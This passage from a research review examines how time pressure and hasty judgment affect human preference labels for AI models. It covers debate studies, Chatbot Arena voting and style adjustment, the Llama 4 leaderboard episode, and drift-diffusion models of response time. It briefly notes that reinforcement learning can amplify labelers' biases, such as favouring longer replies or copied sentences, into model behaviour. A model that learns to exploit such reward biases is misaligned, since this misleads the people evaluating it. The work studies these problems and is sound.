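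Removing the time limit when collecting the training labels did not prevent judges' errors from rising. The reward model based on untimed judgments raised errors by 15.6 points, against 7.4 points for the one based on public preferences. However, the people who made the untimed judgments had never seen the stories, so they had little ability to check even with plenty of time. Their judgments also came from the same kind of question as the test, which may have made that reward model more effective at winning approval on it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that untimed labels are worse than quick ones.

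### Debate studies in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have mostly studied when debate helps, without varying how long judges have. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over the single adviser. The gain reached 15.2% on COVID-19 claims for judges with mainstream beliefs, while skeptical judges who had started with the wrong answer gained 4.7%. Unlike people who read about an unfamiliar science fiction story, these judges began with opinions, so the result extends the evidence on debate to cases where judges could decide quickly from what they already believe.

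*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge performed clearly better with the critic than with the proposer alone for three of five pairs of models, and the critic made no difference for the other two.

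The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a gain, judges checked the solution much less often after receiving a critique, and treated the critique as evidence to summarize. People with 90 seconds may also have to choose between checking an argument and judging it by how it sounds, but experiments with AI judges can't show how a time limit would affect that choice.

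Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds of debate and found no measurable loss, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. If this were also true for human judges, they could read a single criticism and have less to get through within a time limit. It may not be true for them, because in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people decided a quarter of the mistaken debates after one round.

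None of these studies reports assigning time limits at random. The 2022 pilot came closest, since it used two limits within the same round, but the paper doesn't say that they were randomly assigned to questions. The main single-turn study randomized the order in which judges received the three kinds of help, but used a 90-second limit throughout.

The single-turn study collected around 13,000 judgments, counting three for each question in each condition, which was more than enough for a randomized comparison of 90 seconds with five or ten minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers need about 1,250 independent judgments under each of two limits. Repeated judgments by the same people on the same questions carry less information than independent ones, but the study had enough judgments to allow for this.

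## Quick votes on public chatbot comparison sites

On public comparison sites, people judge AI replies without pay, a time limit or any duty to check facts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the best-known site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called its ranking one of the most influential for language models and said billions of dollars of investment were being judged by its scores. Each vote counts equally in that ranking, whether the visitor glanced at the two replies or spent ten minutes looking things up.

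### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any prompt, and two models picked by the site reply side by side. The visitor can vote for either reply, call a tie, say that both are bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena also lets visitors choose two named models to compare, but leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

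Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns votes into a ranking. Each model *m* has a single score, ξ, and the chance that a voter prefers its reply to that of model *m′* is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. OpenAI's reward models used the same curve but scored each output instead of each AI model. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. It shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it gives less weight to each vote on those pairs. On the published scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes.

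By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The average reply was 269 tokens long, so two replies came to roughly 400 words, which would take an average adult about 100 seconds to read. By February 2026, Arena was reporting more than five million votes.

### Votes compared with careful judgments

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against slower judgments. They took a random sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, the top-ranked model at the time, and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The researchers told them to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes on average.

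The last column below, which is not from the paper, estimates how often two people would agree if each favored GPT-4-Turbo as often as they did in the study but their choices were otherwise unrelated.

| Who is compared | Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Agreement | Expected from unrelated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 75% |
| Voters and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 77.8% | 73% |
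| The two experts | Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 79% |
| Voters and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Voters agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with each other, and they attributed most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They attributed the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to prompts with no single right answer.

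The agreement rates look less impressive given how lopsided the comparisons were. GPT-4-Turbo won between 76% and 89% of them, depending on the opponent and who was judging, so two people could agree most of the time by both favoring it. In the comparisons with Llama-2-13B, voters agreed with expert 1 no more often than if they had chosen independently. This estimate of chance agreement is rough because voters could also declare ties, and the paper doesn't explain how ties were counted. Even so, the sample had too few close contests to show how well people vote when two models are nearly equal.

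Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo less often than the experts did. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the votes, compared with 89.4% and 86.9% of the experts' choices. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76.3% of the votes, compared with 82.5% and 89.4%. The experts' choices would have widened its leads by roughly 65 to 170 points on the site's scale. Both groups still preferred GPT-4-Turbo in each pairing, so mistakes by voters can narrow the rating gap between two models without changing their order.

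The study can't show how much of the difference came from speed, because nobody timed the voters and only the experts were told to check facts. Voters also had an advantage, since they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted.

### When many quick votes cancel out

Millions of votes can make up for careless voting only if the mistakes go in different directions. Suppose that a surface cue, such as length, points to the better reply in 60% of pairs. Voters check the content 20% of the time, and when they do, they are right 90% of the time. Otherwise they follow the cue. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

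When the cue points to the better reply, a voter is right 98% of the time. When it points to the worse one, only voters who check can be right, so accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Over all pairs, a single vote is right

$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.18 = 0.66$$

or 66% of the time. Now let three people vote independently on each pair and take the majority. If each has a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Accuracy on the misleading pairs falls from 18% to about 9%, because two voters who check are now needed to outvote the cue. On the other pairs it rises from 98% to almost 100%, but there was little room for improvement.

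| Votes per pair | Cue points to the better reply | Cue misleads | All pairs | All pairs, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 18% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 9% | 63% | 73% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% | 1% | 60% | 84% |

The last column assumes that voters are right 66% of the time on every pair. Pooling votes then improves accuracy a great deal. It also helped somewhat when OpenAI combined three labels per summary in 2020. With the shared cue, pooling lowers accuracy, which settles at 60%, the share of pairs in which the cue is right.

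More checking would help, but the majority vote of a large group would improve little until checking became common. With very many votes per pair, the majority is wrong on nearly every misleading pair unless voters check more than about 56% of the time. Just below that rate, individual votes are about 77% accurate, but the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so the site rarely gets several votes on the same two replies. It instead combines votes on the same two models across many prompts, which means a cue that sways voters biases the combined result only if it appears more often in one model's replies than in the other's.

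Suppose model A writes the better reply in 60% of comparisons with model B, and voters behave as before. If the two models are equally likely to write the longer reply, regardless of which reply is better, A wins about 52% of the votes. This gives A a lead of about 11 points on the site's scale, instead of the 70 it would have if it won 60% of the votes, but several thousand votes are still enough to rank A first. If B always writes the longer reply, A wins only about 12% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

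Random mistakes can also affect rankings when models are close together. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examined 55,000 votes from the site and found that if 10% came from people who didn't care, two of the three models tested could move five places. Such votes are hard to detect because they often look the same as arbitrary choices between two equally good replies.

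Chiang and colleagues tried to detect unusual voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 ordinary users and 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. The method would not flag someone who always picks the longer reply if most other voters did the same.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

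The site's operators began to correct the ranking for surface cues in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added four features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry model: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS was the research organization that ran the site at the time. The chance that a voter prefers A's reply to B's becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma \cdot z\big), \qquad z = \text{normalized}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

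Here *f* is the amount of a feature in each reply, and γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token difference in length counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520 tokens.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one reply is longer by a typical amount (one standard deviation of *z*), the longer reply should win about 56% of the time. This advantage is modest in one comparison, but it recurs across comparisons for a model that nearly always writes more.

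The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational. A reply that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more accurate, in which case the adjustment would remove some credit the model deserved. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Arena later adjusted for emotional tone in *Sentiment Control*, where it again described its analysis as observational and warned that more positive replies may also be better.

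Adjusting the ranking for length can't show whether people who chose longer replies had read them. It also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a model directly on them still gets labels that favor length, unless the developer corrects for it separately.

In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, people compared the chatbots, and each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and could retrain it. One chatbot's median reply grew from 61 tokens, which is often too short to answer a question properly, to 508. Its gap to a reference model shrank from 386 points to 81, or from 207 to 35 after adjusting for style. More than half of the improvement remained after the adjustment, so the replies probably became more useful as well as longer.

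### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted a high score on the site for one of them, Maverick. A different version from the one Meta released had earned the score. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged optimizing that version for the site, and that the version without this optimization did much worse.

The optimized version's replies were full of the features that LMSYS had begun adjusting for eight months earlier. In an example published by Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labeled data, it was asked what time it was and produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis. The two versions of Maverick probably had much the same knowledge, so the difference in their scores suggests that style alone can win many votes. Some people may enjoy a chatty reply even after reading every word, so these voters weren't necessarily in a hurry.

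A second dispute began at the end of that month. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, argued that the site favored large companies, which could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. The Decoder reports that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions.

Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that choosing the best one brought little benefit. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

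That argument applies only to scores inflated by luck. If the best of 50 equally good versions scored well by chance, its score will fall as new people vote. But if it scored well because voters like long, enthusiastic replies, new voters with the same taste will keep its score high. Arena also wrote that any sizable gain had to come from real improvements to a model, which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

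Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Scores based on pre-release votes stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

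### Surge AI and the two-second voter

Surge AI's post *LMArena is a cancer on AI* claims, without giving timing data, that visitors "spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite" and do not check facts. It argues that models can therefore climb the ranking by writing more and adding headings, bold text and emojis, even if what they write is false.

Surge AI rechecked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which is some evidence on accuracy. In one case, a voter preferred a reply that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In another, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

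If every vote had been a choice between two replies, people clicking at random would have disagreed with Surge AI about half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean the voters did no better than chance. But the post doesn't explain how Surge AI chose the 500 votes, whether its reviewers knew how people had voted, or how it treated ties. Even careful people would often disagree if many of the sampled replies were closely matched. The post treats every disagreement as an error by the voter, though some were probably matters of taste.

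The cake pan answer is a clearer mistake, and a voter could have caught it with a minute of arithmetic. But someone who has to ask how two pans compare may believe a confidently worded wrong answer even after reading it slowly, and the site doesn't require or reward checking.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in the argument because free public votes compete with the careful paid judgments it sells. Its customers for data and evaluations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025). In the same interview, Chen compares optimizing for LMArena to optimizing for clickbait. LMArena is also a business. When it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, Latent Space put the annual revenue from its evaluation service at about $30 million.

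Arena's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* covered private testing and which models the site showed, but not the charge that voters are careless. LMArena's general argument for public voting is that human preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex" and that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. This is a reasonable defense of votes on tone or style, where the aim is to measure visitors' preferences, but not of votes in the cake pan example.

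Arena limits daily votes from each internet address, screens for bots and adjusts for style, so Surge AI's claim that the site has no quality control is overstated. But these measures deal with abuse and formatting, and none of them makes voters check anything. Arena has also published its ranking code, kept a public log of changes in method since July 2025, and offered funding for independent research on evaluation. These steps let outsiders audit how the rankings are calculated, but the April 2026 policy still sets no minimum time for a vote.

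### What is known about voters' time

Nobody appears to have published how long the site's visitors spend on each vote, so the claim that they take seconds is unsupported. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* noted in 2024 that no study had described how an average user of such a site behaves. The public voting records don't show how long each vote took either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million of the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and each vote has only one timestamp. The interval between two votes by the same visitor also includes writing a prompt, waiting for the replies and any time away from the screen.

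Their results give some evidence that voters did not become more careless during 2024. When the same two unchanged models were compared repeatedly, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level that year. If voters had been paying less and less attention, that share should have drifted toward 50%. It would also have stayed level if voters had been equally careless throughout, so the result doesn't show that they were careful to begin with. Visitors did get harder to please, since the share of votes for "both are bad" in these repeated comparisons rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

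The same three researchers found stronger evidence of superficial judgment on compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored reply when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered. It chose at random when to do this. New replies appeared as the model wrote them, usually over several seconds, while stored replies typically appeared in full within a fraction of a second.

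In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared votes on 265 texts that had each appeared both gradually and all at once. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once. These differences suggest that voters were not judging the text alone.

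This is a large systematic error, and asking voters for their reasons would not necessarily have exposed it, because they described the difference as one of substance. Reading time may be a factor, since people tend to read along as text appears gradually but skim a full block. Or voters may assume that a slower reply took more effort. The researchers could not separate these explanations, because they knew how long each reply took to appear but not how long anyone spent reading it. The prompts were also unusual, since a reply could be reused only if several people had typed the same prompt, and many were short questions such as what the capital of France is.

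Waiting longer for a reply that was already appearing gradually did not detectably affect the vote, but the reply's length did. A reply about 2.7 times as long as its rival was roughly 14 percentage points more likely to win than one of equal length.

Sites can screen out hasty votes if they record how long each vote takes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both replies. This check and others removed 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 125 of 1,444 in the second. So at most 23% of first-round votes failed the reading-time check, which is hard to reconcile with a typical vote of two seconds. But many of the voters were at a conference on language models and may have been more patient than the public.

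Those voters also usually noticed when one of the two replies was deliberately off-topic, passing 100 of 102 such checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. But a hurried voter could pass these checks too, as with the obvious questions in *PlaylistEval*. In the first round, the longer reply won 72% of the decisive votes, even though the researchers had screened out people who voted too fast to have read both. Some of those longer replies may have been better.

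## Response times recorded with preference choices

A labeling interface can easily record how long each choice takes, but response time is a poor guide to which labels are wrong, because people answer quickly when a comparison is easy as well as when they rush. Fast labels can be more accurate than slow ones in a dataset even if every labeler would do better with more time.

### How easy comparisons hide the cost of haste

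Most researchers who combine response times with preference choices use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed in the 1970s. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts toward the better output at an average rate *v*, and the labeler stops once the total favors either output by an amount *a*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a version in which the chance of choosing the better output and the mean decision time are

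$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The evidence strength *v* is high when one output is clearly better. The threshold *a* measures caution, or how much evidence the labeler wants before choosing.

Suppose *v* is 0.5. A labeler with a threshold of 2 is right on 88% of comparisons and takes about 3.0 time units for each. With a threshold of 1, the same labeler is right on 73% and takes about 0.9 units. Lowering the threshold cuts the time by 70% but more than doubles the error rate, from 12% to 27%.

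| | Careful labeler (*a* = 2) | Hurried labeler (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair (*v* = 1) | 98% right in 1.9 units | 88% right in 0.8 units |
| Medium pair (*v* = 0.5) | 88% right in 3.0 units | 73% right in 0.9 units |
| Hard pair (*v* = 0.25) | 73% right in 3.7 units | 62% right in 1.0 units |

Hurrying lowers accuracy on all three kinds of pair. The careful labeler's quickest answers are still the most accurate, because they come from the easy pairs, so those records alone can't show that hurrying is harmless. The mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues is consistent with this, since people who disagreed with each other had read more slowly.

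Comparing people's average times doesn't solve the problem. A skilled labeler who gets strong evidence (*v* = 1) and hurries is right 88% of the time, and a less skilled but careful one (*v* = 0.5) can match that accuracy by taking four times as long. Such differences in skill and caution could explain why slower debate judges in the single-turn study were no more accurate than faster ones.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, in this model, choice and response time are independent once the evidence strength and threshold are fixed. If one labeler judged the same pair many times with the same caution, the quick answers would be right as often as the slow ones. A response time is informative only because it reflects the pair's difficulty or the labeler's caution, and a single time can't separate the two.

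A time limit, unlike a low threshold, ends the decision whether or not the labeler has enough evidence. If a labeler uses all the available time *T* and then picks whichever output the evidence favors, the chance of being right is Φ(*v*√*T*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each extra unit of time raises that chance by less than the one before. With *v* at 0.5, the chance is 69% after one unit, 84% after four and 93% after nine.

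These formulas leave out the time needed to take in the options. Li and colleagues estimated that this averaged 0.37 seconds when people chose between snacks. Reading the two flea summaries takes about twenty seconds, so much of the recorded time in a text comparison may be reading time. Choices between long outputs may therefore look harder than they are. A labeler can also save time by skipping text, which in the model would weaken the evidence rather than lower the threshold.

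### Random mistakes and shortcuts

In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying lowers the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, which adds random error. This moves accuracy toward 50% but never below it, as long as the evidence points to the better output. Relying on a surface cue could push accuracy below 50% on comparisons where the cue favors the worse output.

Suppose hurried labelers notice only length, which pulls them toward the longer output with a strength of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, they choose the longer output 73% of the time, whether or not it is better.

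| | Longer output is better | Longer output is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labeler, judging content | 88% right | 88% right |
| Hurried labeler, judging content | 73% right | 73% right |
| Hurried labeler, judging length | 73% right | 27% right |

Only the pairs in which length misleads can tell the two kinds of haste apart.

An experimenter could also count which way choices flip when the limit gets shorter, which doesn't require a gold answer for each pair. The test would use a set of pairs in which careful labelers choose the longer output half the time. If haste adds only random error, about as many choices should flip toward the shorter output as toward the longer one. If hurried labelers judge by length, most flips should be toward the longer output.

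Response times recorded without a limit are weaker evidence, but they can still be useful if several people judge the same pair, which holds the material constant. If people notice length first and check content later, quick answers should favor the longer output more than slow ones do. But quick and slow labelers may also differ in skill or taste, so the best version of this test would have the same people judge the same pairs at different speeds.

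### Estimating how strongly people prefer an output

Since 2024, several groups have used response times to estimate the strength of a preference rather than to find wrong labels. Choices alone give little information about strength when nearly everyone chooses the same way. With a threshold of 1, raising the evidence strength from 2 to 3 increases the share of people choosing the better output only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The same change shortens the mean decision time by about 30%, from 0.48 units to 0.33, which is much easier to detect.

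Li and colleagues combined the two measurements by counting each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time:

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{E[\text{choice}]}{E[T]}$$

The researchers tested the use of response times in a system that had a fixed total time to find a person's favorite option from comparisons. The data came from three earlier experiments. In one, 42 people chose between gambles on foods, and in another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. The researchers fitted a model to each participant and used it to simulate new answers. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times along with choices than when it used choices alone.

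The simulated participants followed the same model that the method assumes, so this result shows what response times could add if people behave that way. People evidently differ a great deal in caution, since the fitted thresholds in the food-gamble data ranged from 0.72 to 2.47. If *v* were 0.5 for everyone, the least cautious participant would choose the better option 67% of the time, and the most cautious would do so 92% of the time but take more than eight times as long.

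Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural-network reward models. They used images from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated pictures, but simulated the choices and response times from an existing reward model's scores. Their method recovered those scores more accurately than training on choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone can't always reveal the preferences of a new type of person, and that response times can solve this problem. The paper assumes the same fixed threshold for everyone.

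Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover that average from samples that didn't identify who had made each choice. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to that average, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from choices alone leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Measured as an angle, their estimate was about 4 degrees off, compared with 6 or 7 for choices alone, which is a small improvement. The choices had no correct answer, so the result can't be used to judge the accuracy of fast answers.

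Hurrying labelers could bias the results of all of these methods. If labelers halve their threshold *a* to meet a deadline, *v*/*a* doubles, so an estimate that combines choices with response times makes their preferences look twice as strong. An estimate from choices alone is proportional to *av*, so it would be half as large for the same preferences. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone shares one threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

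*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) made weaker assumptions and tested the use of real response times from choices between chatbot replies. Its method treats faster choices as stronger preferences, but ranks comparisons only within groups of similar ones, such as those by the same annotator. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers judged replies to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments per comparison. Response times did not help with this dataset, and agreement between annotators identified clear preferences better than speed did. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points.

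The failure might be due to how MultiPref recorded time. Annotators also had to rate how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and justify their answers, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying simpler tasks. So far, the encouraging results come from simulations and choices about money, and the one test that used real response times for chatbot replies found no benefit.

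### Experiments with a deadline and a new interface

Experimenters have to vary time pressure to learn how haste affects accuracy. Haduong and Smith (2024) did so in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asking 302 participants to judge whether hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words were genuine or fake. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their own.

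Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order. Under the ordinary rule, a correct answer earned $0.50. Another rule also deducted $0.80 for each wrong answer. Under the deadline rule, participants earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They could still answer after that, but without the bonus.

Participants averaged about 30 seconds per review without the deadline and 20 seconds with it. They hurried more than they needed to, and accuracy fell slightly. The threat of losing money did not slow people down, which suggests that penalties for mistakes won't necessarily make labelers take more care.

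The small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that haste is harmless, because people working without AI help are right about 55% of the time on this kind of task and had little accuracy to lose. Haste may matter more when a summary contradicts its source, since a labeler who has time to read both can often find the error.

The deadline had a larger effect on participants who also saw a ChatGPT explanation of the AI's verdict. They became less likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, and less likely to reject wrong advice after a correct one. This looks more like random error than a consistent lean toward the AI, which would have led them to accept more of the correct advice as well.

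*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) covers a task much closer to ordinary preference labeling. Six trained annotators at Google received a daily rate regardless of how many summaries they judged. They picked the best of five summaries in their usual interface. In a new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked and could highlight every occurrence of a word in the article and summaries. They judged summaries of 500 documents with each interface, with three annotators per document.

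Annotators took longer with the new interface, but average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The drop can't be attributed to the extra time, because ranking several summaries is harder than picking one, the documents were different, and the annotators had used the old interface for six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations with the new interface, so practice probably explains part of the gap.

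All six annotators called the highlighting tool useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Nouns made up 64% of the highlighted words, so annotators may have been checking whether a summary mentioned the same things as the article. Such a check can catch an invented name but not a reversed claim, such as the one about Comfortis.

The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, and Gooding and colleagues found a significant relationship between these changes and agreement. The changes could help explain long response times, since a slow annotator who switches back and forth is probably facing a hard decision, while one who doesn't switch may only be reading slowly.

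Haduong and Smith randomized the order of the payment rules, but their task was not a preference comparison and the deadline affected only the bonus. Gooding and colleagues used preference comparisons but changed both the task and the interface. None of the studies of response times randomly assigned people to short and long time limits on ordinary comparisons of AI outputs, so none measured how much a shorter limit reduces accuracy.

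### What test questions can detect

Test questions with known answers check for careless work more directly than response times do. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends questions that have nearly certain answers and a format similar to the ordinary work. In an experiment on the recruitment site Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks.

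But questions with nearly certain answers are a poor way to detect moderate haste. In the drift-diffusion model, a hurried labeler (*a* = 1) still answers a very easy question (*v* = 2) correctly 98% of the time. They would have a 48% chance of passing 40 such questions in a row, despite being right only 73% of the time on medium pairs. Someone clicking at random would have only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

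The paper describes carelessness in two ways. In one, a labeler either judges properly or chooses at random. In the other, carelessness shrinks the effect of the quality gap on the choice, much as a lower threshold does. Both push choice probabilities toward 50%, so neither describes a labeler who always picks the longer output. Detecting such a labeler would require test questions in which the longer output is clearly worse.

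Some inconsistent labels have little to do with haste. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave the same chatbot reply ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 cases to the person having no real preference and only four to problems such as confusion about the task. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and more time would not have helped them settle on one rating.

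Response time can also be an unreliable measure of preference strength. In the drift-diffusion model, decisions take longest when there is no evidence either way. But a labeler who doesn't care which of two greetings is better may click at once, and the fast response would then suggest a strong preference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the effect of distress when it shifts only some of the labels, and the same arithmetic applies to haste. If people make one label in five in a hurry, and hurrying makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the longer output, the overall preference for longer outputs rises by three points. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, that adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward scores. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen this preference, as it did with copied sentences in 2019.

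They also propose using timestamps to estimate how long people have been working and whether their choices drift during a session. A growing preference for long outputs late in the day would suggest fatigue. A developer could rule out a change in the material by giving people the same kinds of pairs early and late in a session, in random order.
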